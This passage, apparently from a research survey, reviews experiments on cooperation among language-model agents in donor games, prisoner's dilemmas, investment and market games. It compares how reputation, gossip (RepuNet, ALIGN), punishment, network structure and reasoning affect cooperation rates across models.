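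It is also unclear why Claude improved. Its agents started out more generous than GPT-4o's, but only slightly more generous than Gemini's. Selection may have helped. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out, while this happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. They also suggest that models may be biased in how they rewrite advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to raise the numbers when it edits a strategy, gifts will increase even if generous agents are no more likely to survive.

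To separate the two causes, an experiment needs a control group in which agents inherit strategies but survive by chance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a different task. Groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, and agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When the software removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although with ten runs this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The market did significantly better than the control, so selection had an effect, but it may not explain the entire rise. The donor game has no such control, so its results do not establish that reputation made generous agents more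 successful.

### Paying to punish

In a second version of the donor game, a donor can also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Experiments with people have found that such costly punishment can support cooperation. When Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents this option, average wealth increased for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o.

Gemini did worse with punishment because its agents used it in 14.29 per cent of encounters, compared with 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.06 per cent for Claude. Each punishment destroys three units for every one the punisher spends, and units lost early can no longer multiply through later gifts. Gemini's individual runs can be plotted on a scale of about 40 units with punishment, compared with 600 without it.

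Claude's gain is harder to explain, because its agents almost never punished. They did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters, which is about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, if both games of each generation count. So few punishments can hardly have changed the results by themselves. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the added instructions warn agents that others may punish them. The warning might also have changed the strategies Claude wrote at the start, or the difference could be chance, given how much Claude's runs varied. Vallinder and Hughes did not test these possibilities. A version that includes the warning but disables punishment would help to distinguish between them.

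Other experiments also give little reason to think that LLM agents cooperate because they punish well. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents could join a group whose members could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people in a comparable experiment (18.3), but it gave only 0.06 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 among people. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 0.60 punishments per reward and contributed only 5.4 tokens.

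*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size it tested. The models punished the wrong targets. Retaliation does not explain this, because being punished in one round had almost no correlation with punishing in the next. The models that most often punished cooperators were already doing so in round 1.

### Who keeps the record, and when the game ends

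In the donor game, the software records every gift and shows the next donor an accurate history. Agents don't have to report anything, so they cannot distort the record by lying, staying silent or taking bribes. Judgement is decentralised, since each agent decides for itself what the record means, but observation and record-keeping are centralised. The experiment therefore tests whether models respond to reliable information about reputation, but does not test whether they would produce that information themselves. As a next step, Vallinder and Hughes suggest letting recipients write reviews of donors, which is the approach that later experiments with gossip take.

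Zhu and colleagues raise this objection too, and add that cooperation is not an equilibrium because the game has a finite horizon. Their proof assumes that agents know the number of rounds, but the agents in the donor game do not. The prompts give the current round but never the total, which Vallinder and Hughes left out to prevent this reasoning. An agent that believes the probability of another round is at least 0.5 could have reason to give, because c/b is 0.5.

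The agents still speculate about when the game will end. One of Claude's strategies is to give more in the last 14 per cent of rounds, which the agent has no way of identifying, and another is to give less after round 15, although every game lasts only 12 rounds. Selection could also favour giving nothing in the last round, even if no agent knows which round is last. The prompts number the rounds, so an agent that happened to give nothing in round 12 would keep its units without losing any later donations, and would be more likely to survive. Over enough generations such strategies should spread and agents should start refusing in progressively earlier rounds, but ten generations may be too few for this to happen.

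Agents have a further reason to refuse to give, because only the richer half of each group survives and a gift takes one unit from the donor while giving a rival two. In the standard donation game, another agent's wealth does no harm, so the donor game is a harder test than the usual condition on b and c implies. This makes the success of some Claude groups more notable, but it also means some of GPT-4o's caution could be a sensible response to competition.

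### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. No one appears to have published a rerun of the donor game, with its inherited strategies, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiments change both the game and the models.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Populations of 12 then evolved by copying successful types until one type took over. When all three types started equally common and players made no errors, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. They did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, taking over in 70 per cent of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that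 this reverses OpenAI's last place in the donor game. But the same two players met for 1,000 rounds, so the result concerns direct reciprocity and cannot show whether GPT-5.4 Mini would help a stranger with a good record.

Without individual records, selection can work against cooperation in newer models as well. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who chose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and between selfish and collective instructions. Users tended to copy others with higher earnings. Their agents played three group games and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they could not form reputations for one another. In the larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and total earnings were low. Willis and colleagues did not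 run a version with visible records, so whether reputation could prevent this decline is untested in their setting.

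## RepuNet: private gossip and the choice of partners

In the donor game, software kept an accurate record of every gift and chose who met whom. RepuNet leaves both jobs to the agents, who form their own opinions of one another, share some of them privately, and decide whom to deal with again. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested RepuNet in three social dilemmas, and cooperation ended at 85 to 98 per cent in all of them. Agents did almost as well when they relied only on their own dealings with one another, so gossip contributed little to this result.

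### Opinions and links

The first of RepuNet's two levels consists of opinions, which each agent keeps in its own database. An opinion is a short text with a score from −1 to 1, and it applies to one role in one scenario, since a reliable investor may be an unreliable borrower. To update an opinion, the language model reads the old one and the latest encounter, then writes a new text and score without using a formula. Each agent also keeps an opinion of how others see it, which Ren and colleagues included to encourage agents to protect their reputation.

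The second level is a network of links. A link from A to B means that A is willing to deal with B again. Links run one way, so B may still count A as a partner after A has dropped B. All agents start without links and find partners by chance or by choosing those with good reputations.

### One encounter from start to finish

A longer version of the paper (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for each step. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose agents A and B play this game, and A cooperates while B defects.

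1. A writes an opinion of B, or revises the one it has, and updates its opinion of itself.
2. A decides whether to make or keep a link to B, based on A's own character description, the encounter and the new opinion.
3. A decides whether it is pleased or displeased enough with B to tell somebody.
4. If so, A picks a listener, C, from the agents in its database.
5. C summarises what A said and rates how credible it is on a five-point scale. The rating depends on C's opinion of A and on how much of the gossip C heard earlier seemed unreliable. C also decides whether to repeat the story to others.
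6. C updates its opinion of B. If C has dealt with B before, it decides whether to keep its link to B. If the two have never met, C cannot make a link, however good the report.

B goes through the same steps after earning 5 points at A's expense. Each agent judges an encounter by its own values, so a selfish B may well be pleased and recommend A to others. RepuNet has no shared norm that would make A and B assess the encounter the same way.

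Private gossip of this kind spreads slowly. After B defects once in a group of 20, only the victim and one listener know about it, whereas public gossip would inform all 19 others at once. If B's next partner is chosen at random, the chance that it knows is 2/19, or 11 per cent. Under image scoring with b = 5 and c = 1, donors had to know a recipient's record in more than 20 per cent of encounters. The chance that B's next partner knows would reach 21 per cent after two defections and 53 per cent after five, if every victim and listener were different and nobody repeated the story.

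### The three scenarios

Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times with groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. They set no fixed number of rounds and stopped when the cooperation rate had levelled off. This leaves some doubt about whether cooperation would have lasted, since generosity in several Gemini groups in the donor game rose for some generations and then collapsed.

The first scenario was the prisoner's dilemma described above, with changing partners.

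In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to reduce energy use, and could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation with others. Ren and colleagues adapted it from a field experiment that Erez Yoeli and others ran with people. They describe the drawback of joining only as inconvenience and attach no points to it, so the temptation to stay out comes entirely from the wording of the prompts.

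The third scenario was an investment game. Each agent started with 10 units and was randomly made an investor or a trustee. The trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds. If the investor accepted, its investment doubled, and the trustee then either kept to the agreement or broke it. For example, if an investor put in 10 units and the trustee promised to return 12 of the resulting 20, the trustee would earn 8 by keeping its word and 20 by breaking it.

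The control groups had the same kind of agents, with descriptions, memories and a network of links, but they did not gossip or write opinions. Ren and colleagues also tested the system without gossip and, separately, without reputation. The figures are average cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% (±4) | 85% (±3) | 98% (±2) |
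| Reputation without gossip | 90% (±4) | 81% (±4) | 96% (±1) |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% (±21) | 29% (±7) | 26% (±34) |
| Neither | 9% (±7) | 19% (±6) | 17% (±8) |

The large difference between the top and bottom rows also appeared with models other than GPT-4o mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues found an increase from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not test these models in the other two scenarios.

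### What the separate parts contributed

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, with overlapping margins of error in every scenario. Ren and colleagues conclude that direct encounters matter more than gossip. In a group of 20, agents can learn about one another first-hand, especially if they keep returning to partners they like. RepuNet's success therefore looks more like direct reciprocity with a choice of partners than like indirect reciprocity. Gossip should matter more in a group of thousands, where most encounters are between strangers, but all these experiments used 20 agents.

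Removing reputation reduced cooperation far more. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation then fell below 20 per cent, but in their figures this happened only when they removed gossip as well. With gossip alone, the prisoner's dilemma groups still cooperated 46 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for groups with neither. Gossip therefore seems to have had some effect even when agents did not record opinions. In the investment game, the margin of error for gossip alone is larger than the average, so the runs differed widely.

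Ren and colleagues did not test the choice of partners separately. All four conditions had a network, so no group of agents formed opinions but had to accept assigned partners. The results therefore cannot show how much of the cooperation came from avoiding defectors and how much from treating known defectors differently.

The opinions may also have worked partly as reminders. An agent with RepuNet regularly writes about how others see it, and a control agent never does, so models may cooperate more just because the prompt keeps mentioning reputation. Giving agents opinions that belong to other members of the group would test this, because it would keep the reminder but make the information useless.

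Agents that cooperated more had better reputations in all three scenarios (p < 0.001). Ren and colleagues see this as evidence of a feedback loop in which cooperation improves an agent's reputation, which in turn encourages further cooperation. The correlation supports only the first of these effects. Agents judge each other by their conduct, so the correlation would appear even if reputation had no influence on later behaviour.

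### Mostly praise

Ren and colleagues used an automatic classifier on the gossip in the energy scenario and found that about 90 per cent of it was positive. One agent, for example, praised another's "perspective on the program as an empowering opportunity". Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say prefer negative gossip. The agents that others talked about most also tended to have the best reputations.

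It is less clear that the models are biased. With 85 per cent of agents in the programme, most of the news was good, so an impartial observer would also have sent mostly praise. A test for bias would compare how often agents gossip after good encounters and after bad ones. The quoted message also praises what an agent said about the programme, and agents can easily earn such praise when they spend most of their time talking.

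The shortage of criticism may help explain why gossip added so little. Because praise cannot create a link between agents that have never met, gossip changes who deals with whom mainly through criticism, which can break an existing link. If nine messages in ten are positive, few can have that effect.

### Clusters of cooperators

Ren and colleagues show how the network developed in one of the five runs of each scenario. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations gradually formed dense clusters and left defectors with few links or none. Without RepuNet, agents in the prisoner's dilemma made few links, those in the energy scenario linked to almost anyone, and those in the investment game formed loose clusters that later fell apart as trustees broke their agreements.

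Clusters could help sustain cooperation as well as result from it, since an agent surrounded by cooperators has less contact with defectors. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà studied the effect of network structure on its own by placing 40 agents running Llama-3.3-70B on fixed networks. The agents played the same prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours for 50 steps, without gossip or a choice of partners. At step 30, the software switched six agents to defection, after which they could adapt again.

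They compared three kinds of network. In a small-world network, agents link mostly to near neighbours, who are often linked to each other, and a few links connect distant agents. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. In a random network, every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked.

| Network | Highest cooperation | Lowest after the shock | Average over last 10 steps | Inequality of payoffs (Gini) |
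|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 80% | 45% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Random | 78% | 43% | 55% | 0.36 |
| Scale-free | 80% | 35% | 46% | 0.42 |

Cooperation was similar on all three networks before the shock but differed afterwards. On the small-world network it returned to near its earlier level within eight steps, while on the scale-free network it rose briefly and then fell again. De Curtò and de Zarzà suggest that tightly connected groups of cooperators resist the spread of defection. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in earnings, from 0 when everyone earns the same towards 1 when one agent earns everything. Hubs earn more partly because they play more games per step, which accounts for much of the inequality.

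The comparison uses a single run per network. Ten runs on the small-world network gave an average of 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 65, which implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 6 percentage points. The 5-point gap between the small-world and random networks could easily be chance. The 14-point gap between the small-world and scale-free networks is less likely to be, but more runs are needed to confirm it. Language models also had limited influence, because the formula that updated an agent's tendency to cooperate gave 40 per cent of the weight to imitating neighbours, 35 per cent to the agent's own payoffs and 25 per cent to the model's advice.

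If the result holds, it matters for systems like RepuNet, where agents choose their own links. When the agents all seek out the few with the best reputations, those few become hubs, and the network may come to resemble the one that recovered worst.

### Leaving a partner and refusing to help

In the donation game, an agent can punish a defector only by refusing to help it, and onlookers may mistake this for defection. If the agent instead cuts its link to the defector, the two stop meeting, so the agent never has to refuse help and nobody can hold a refusal against it. Roberts relied on the same advantage in his model, where donors choose their recipients.

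Leaving can also be a stronger threat than staying and defecting. Suppose B has a partner that will cooperate until B defects, and let w be the probability of another round. B can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total if it keeps cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. If B defects and its partner stays but defects from then on, B gets 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, so cooperation earns B more when w is above 0.5. If the partner leaves and B remains alone, earning nothing, cooperation earns B more when w is above 0.4.

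But B may not remain alone. Suppose that in a fraction f of later rounds B finds a new partner that trusts it, takes 5 points and loses that partner too. Cooperation then pays only if

w(1 − f) > 0.4.

If B can find a new victim in 60 per cent of rounds or more, no probability of another round is high enough for the threat of leaving to deter it. The threat's effectiveness therefore depends on how quickly potential partners learn of an agent's bad reputation. In a large group they would learn of it through gossip, but an agent that could return under a new name would escape its reputation.

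A can also lose points by leaving B. Two agents that both defect still earn 1 point each, so if an agent without a partner earns nothing, A is worse off unless it can find a better partner. This is easier in a group with many cooperators, so partner choice is better at protecting existing cooperation than at starting it among defectors.

### When an accusation is false

If A misjudges B or lies about B, C may believe A. Under simple standing, B could restore its reputation the next time it helped somebody, as long as others saw or heard about it. In RepuNet, C may cut its link to B and so lose the chance to see B behave well. With random pairings in a group of 20, two given agents meet once every 19 rounds on average, but B and C may meet much less often if C chooses partners by reputation.

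Even then, C may defect because it expects B to defect. B would then have good reason to think badly of C and could truthfully tell others what C did. A false report could therefore create a real conflict between two cooperative agents. B also cannot answer A's accusation, because it was not present when A made it.

RepuNet has some protection against this. C can make a new link after a good encounter with B, so exclusion need not be permanent, and its credibility rating should make it doubt agents with a record of unreliable gossip. The rating is much less useful when the accuser has a good reputation and has made a mistake. Ren and colleagues did not plant false gossip, so they did not measure how many innocent agents lose partners or how soon they recover. The "dishonesty" they report in the investment game refers to trustees that broke their agreements.

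### Does RepuNet depend on altruists?

Zhu and colleagues say that RepuNet seeks altruistic agents, whereas they are interested in agents that care only about their own payoff. The descriptions that Ren and colleagues gave their agents partly support this. In every scenario, ten of the 20 agents are altruistic or community-minded and the other ten are self-interested. One of the self-interested agents in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a 53-year-old Irishman who often maximises his own gains "even at the expense of others". Ren and colleagues also count it as a success when agents put the collective interest above their own convenience.

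However, the altruists alone cannot account for the results. With RepuNet, participation in the energy programme was 85 per cent, which means that 17 of the 20 agents joined on average, including at least seven of the ten self-interested agents. Altruistic descriptions did not guarantee cooperation either. In the groups without RepuNet, about four of the 20 agents joined, so at least six of the ten community-minded agents stayed out. RepuNet therefore changed the behaviour of self-interested agents as well as altruists.

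The objection does identify a gap in the evidence, because Ren and colleagues never tested a group made up entirely of self-interested agents. Their altruists may have supplied the early cooperation that made good partners worth finding, and without them a group might never have formed its first cluster. The descriptions of self-interested agents in the prisoner's dilemma also leave room for generosity, since they cover only what a person "tends" or "often" chooses to do. The descriptions in the energy scenario are stricter, since those agents put their own comfort first and decide only by what benefits them.

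## ALIGN: public gossip among self-interested agents

In ALIGN, the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network, Zhu and colleagues instructed every agent to pursue only its own payoff and sent every message to the whole group. In RepuNet, by contrast, half of the agents in the groups were altruistic or community-minded, and agents gossiped to one chosen listener at a time. ALIGN's public gossip raised cooperation in the donation game with all eight language models tested. With four of the models, cooperation rose from zero to at least 94 per cent.

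### How agents act and report

Each encounter has an actor, which makes a choice, and a witness, which sees it. The other agents, called the audience, learn about the choice only from the witness's message. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness.

Each agent is a language model with a private memory, an action module that makes choices and a gossip module that writes messages. Each module has its own prompt, which describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational and states the discount factor. Zhu and colleagues stress that this self-interested goal includes no instruction to cooperate or pay attention to reputation. However, the donor's prompt states that the recipient will publish a permanent message about the donor's choice.

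In one encounter between agents running o4-mini, John was the donor and Emma the recipient. John's prompt contained its past encounters and every message in the public log. John decided to help, explaining that refusing would save one unit now but lose about five units each time it was a recipient later. The software stored this reflection in John's memory for use in later decisions.

The recipient then had to choose one of five tones for its report: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint (mild disappointment) or criticism (harsh). It chose praise and wrote "Thank you, John, for your generosity", adding that the donor's one unit had brought it five. The software added this message to the log, where all later donors could read it.

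The message contains both an observation and a judgement, so a reader that disagrees with the praise still learns what happened. In its reflection, the recipient reasoned that praise supports a norm of generosity from which it would benefit later. In theory, its report does not affect its own payoff, so the model assumed a benefit that does not exist in the theory, and this assumption favoured an honest report.

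The log also records who wrote each message, so it contains the information that simple standing requires. Zhu and colleagues put the whole log into every prompt, which works for a few dozen messages. They concede that this would not scale to large populations, and suggest retrieving only the messages relevant to the current partner. But if a search returned only messages about that partner, a donor would not see the records of the agents the partner had refused, so it could not tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

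### The donation game with and without gossip

Each group had nine agents, with b = 5 and c = 1. The game had 36 encounters, one for each pair of agents, so no agent could repay a partner. Each agent decided four times whether to give. In the open-ended version, agents read in their prompt that rounds would continue indefinitely, but the software stopped after 36 encounters. Zhu and colleagues ran every condition five times. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped.

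| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classed as chat models* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| *Classed as reasoning models* | | | | | |
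| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |

Gossip made a large difference in the open-ended game, where chat models with gossip cooperated 87 per cent of the time on average and reasoning models 85 per cent. The two kinds of model differed more when the game had a known end, which made cooperation against their interest. Theory predicts that every agent will then refuse to help. The four reasoning models and two of the chat models almost always refused, but GPT-4o Mini kept helping and Llama 4 Maverick helped about half the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that chat models often cooperate when it is against their interest, but this describes GPT-4o Mini far better than the other chat models.

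In the open-ended game, the margins of error on the averages for Gemini (±22 points) and Qwen3 (±24 points) are about as large as five runs can produce, so some of their groups must have cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. This fits the theory, in which universal help and universal refusal are both equilibria. The first donors read an empty log, so their guesses about the others can decide whether the group cooperates. One Gemini donor refused because it had no history to go on and no prospect of meeting the same partner again, but it overlooked the message that would follow.

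The recipients' messages also differed. Most models praised donors that helped. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticised it, whereas chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. Zhu and colleagues see the criticism as a more active use of gossip to deter defection. But later donors can still learn from a neutral comment, and the groups running DeepSeek Chat and Llama cooperated 94 per cent of the time.

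### How models respond to the discount factor

Since c/b is 0.2, the theory predicts refusal at γ = 0.1 and allows cooperation at 0.5 and 0.99. Three of the four reasoning models closely matched the prediction at γ = 0.1, with cooperation rates between 0 and 4 per cent. Agents using the fourth, Kimi-K2, helped about half the time at γ = 0.1 and not much more often at higher values.

GPT-4o Mini did not respond to the discount factor. Its agents helped every time at γ = 0.1, although this left some of them worse off than if nobody had helped. An agent that gave first and then alternated between receiving and giving ended with about −0.5 points, because the first unit it gave counted in full while the five it got back counted as only half a point. Llama 4 Maverick was erratic, cooperating more at γ = 0.1 than at 0.5.

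The reflections suggest that at least one model calculated the payoffs of helping and refusing. At γ = 0.5, a donor running DeepSeek Reasoner put the value of helping at about 2 and that of refusing at about −0.333. The first number is the theoretical value. The second is the payoff of an agent that refuses once and never receives help again, but keeps helping others at a loss to itself on all its later turns as donor. That agent could get zero by refusing everyone, an option missing from both the donor's calculation and Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium proof. The donor's decision to help was still right, because 2 is also more than zero.

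These results show that some models respond to the discount factor in the prompt, but not that they can identify the threshold. An agent that simply treats 0.1 as low and 0.5 as fairly high would behave the same way. Testing values just below and just above 0.2, or changing b and c with γ fixed, would better distinguish these explanations.

### Three other games

Zhu and colleagues also tried ALIGN in three other open-ended games, again with γ = 0.99. Each cell below gives the figure without gossip, then the figure with gossip.

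| Model | Two-sided game: cooperation | Investment game: share invested | Market: high-quality goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% → 68% | 20% → 42% | 17% → 71% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 91% → 95% | 39% → 47% | 0% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5% → 23% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% → 17% | 19% → 24% | 0% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 11% → 99% |
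| o4-mini | 0% → 95% | 0% → 32% | 82% → 83% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 99% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% → 49% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 67% |

In the two-sided game, both partners decide at the same time whether to pay 1 unit to give the other 5, and each then reports on the other. Five agents met in ten pairs. The threshold for γ is again 0.2, so cooperation is no harder to justify than in the ordinary donation game. Even so, with gossip, Llama cooperated 17 per cent of the time, down from 94 in the ordinary game, and Gemini 23 per cent, down from 60. The reasoning models held up better, although Qwen3 fell from 69 to 49 per cent. When the agents knew when the game would end, all models except GPT-4o Mini cooperated at most 5 per cent of the time.

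In the investment game, an investor sends any part of its units to a responder, the software triples them, and the responder returns as much as it chooses. Both then gossip about each other. The investor gains only if it gets back more than a third of the tripled amount. With gossip, DeepSeek Reasoner's investors sent 70 per cent of their units and its responders returned 47 per cent of the tripled amount, so both sides profited on average. Results varied a great deal between runs, and several of the smaller increases could be due to chance.

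Kimi-K2's investors sent nothing in any run, with or without gossip. This shows a weakness of reputation in games where one side has to trust first. If nobody invests, responders have nothing to return, so witnesses have no good conduct to report and investors never learn whom to trust.

The market had six sellers and six buyers. A seller secretly chooses high or low quality and earns one point more from low quality, whatever the buyer orders. A buyer can order a customised product, order a standard product or buy nothing. After paying, the buyer gains 3 points from a customised product if the quality is high and nothing if it is low. A standard product gains it 2 points if the quality is high and 1 if it is low, so the customised product is the better choice when the chance of high quality is above one half. The seller earns two points more from a customised order than from a standard one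 at either quality. After each sale, the buyer posts a review.

With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised high-quality production from 11 to 99 per cent, customised orders from 8 to 95 per cent, and average discounted earnings from 6.2 to 14.2 points. With Kimi-K2, sellers became just as reliable, but most buyers still did not trust them and placed customised orders only 38 per cent of the time.

The market results also contradict the division between the two kinds of model. Without reviews, low quality is always more profitable, yet o4-mini's sellers supplied high quality 82 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini, which helped readily in the other games, never supplied high quality without reviews and rarely did so with them. One possible reason is that the prompts for the donation game and the two-sided game call the helpful action "cooperate", while the market prompt only offers high or low quality.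 A model that favours the word "cooperate" might therefore help in those two games but not in the market.

### What words add to a signal

The models behind the leading eight norms need only two reputations, good and bad, while ALIGN's agents write messages of up to 150 words. To test whether the words matter, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. The prompt explained that 1 signalled approval and 0 a warning in one version, and left the digits unexplained in the other. All three columns show cooperation in the open-ended donation game.

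| Model | Written gossip | 0/1 with an agreed meaning | 0/1 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% |

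Cooperation fell most when digits with no agreed meaning replaced written gossip. It averaged 86 per cent with written gossip, 77 per cent with digits explained in the prompt and 43 per cent with unexplained digits. With explained digits, four models cooperated as much as they did with written gossip, or slightly more. The other four cooperated less, by 13 to 33 points, but the runs varied so much that none of these differences is clear on its own. The data support the conclusion that agents need to agree on what a signal means, and that ordinary language gives them this agreement from the start. This is narrower than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that digits cannot fully replace natural language.

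An example from o4-mini suggests how the lack of a convention undermines cooperation. A donor refused to give because no established convention guaranteed that a signal would affect its reputation. The recipient then sent 0 to mark the refusal, as an agreed code would have required. The donor could probably have guessed what 0 meant, but it could not count on other donors to act on it. Written criticism leaves much less room for that doubt, since each agent can expect the others to understand it.

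Language models get this shared understanding from training on human text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that models may also have absorbed human assumptions about reputation, politeness and punishment. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) instead uses small, randomly initialised networks that exchange a single number with no prior meaning and learn only from their payoffs in the donation game. It studies whether reputation can emerge under those conditions, whereas ALIGN shows what agents can do when they already have the concepts of praise and blame.

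Written messages could have a second advantage over digits, but this test had little chance of showing it. A message can explain that a donor refused because the recipient had a record of refusing others, while a digit gives only the sender's verdict. The explanation matters when a group contains defectors that others ought to refuse. All agents in these groups pursued the same goal with the same model, so the most cooperative runs had almost no defectors to refuse. A fairer comparison would include a few committed defectors and count how often donors lose their good reputation for refusing them.

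### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning models: better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may work against it. In their public goods game, chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. They classed contributions of five tokens or fewer as free riding, which accounted for 69 per cent of o1-mini's contributions, 51 per cent of o1-preview's and none of the chat models'.

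Agents in their game gained little from a good record. The software multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven each token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents also received new identifiers every round and could not send messages, so they could not build reputations. Members of one group could reward contributors within the same round, but agents running o1-mini chose that group only 28 per cent of the time. In the group without rewards, one such agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

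Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative by nature. The public goods results do not contradict this, because no version of the game let agents earn a lasting reputation. The results also do not show that cooperation falls steadily as models reason more. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

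Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues' grouping is also questionable, because Moonshot AI released Kimi-K2-Instruct as a model that answers without long thinking. That may be why it behaves much like a chat model in the donation game. Their cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran with thinking switched on (Reasoner) and off (Chat). Both versions always refused to cooperate when there was no gossip or the game had a known end, and both cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time with gossip in the open-ended donation game. Thinking helped in the harder cases, removing the unprofitable cooperation at γ = 0.1 and raising cooperation in the two-sided game from 68 to 100 per cent. These results support Zhu and colleagues' view, but also show that a model without extended thinking can respond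 to most of the same incentives.

Affonso (2026) made a similar comparison in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a much larger survey that tested 25 models on 38 games. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. Across all models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning capability did.

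Newer models also differ in how they play as a known end approaches. In Affonso's ten-round games, where the prompt announced the last round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. The theory for payoff-maximising players fits GPT-5 Nano best and Claude worst, and greater capability does not explain this order.

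The difference from ALIGN may come from the instructions. Affonso's sample prompt gives the rules and the history of play but no goal. ALIGN's prompts instruct agents to maximise their own payoff, so its experiments test whether a model can work out what serves that goal. Affonso's survey is closer to a test of how models behave by default. A model that is generous by default can still refuse every stranger when its owner asks it to be selfish.

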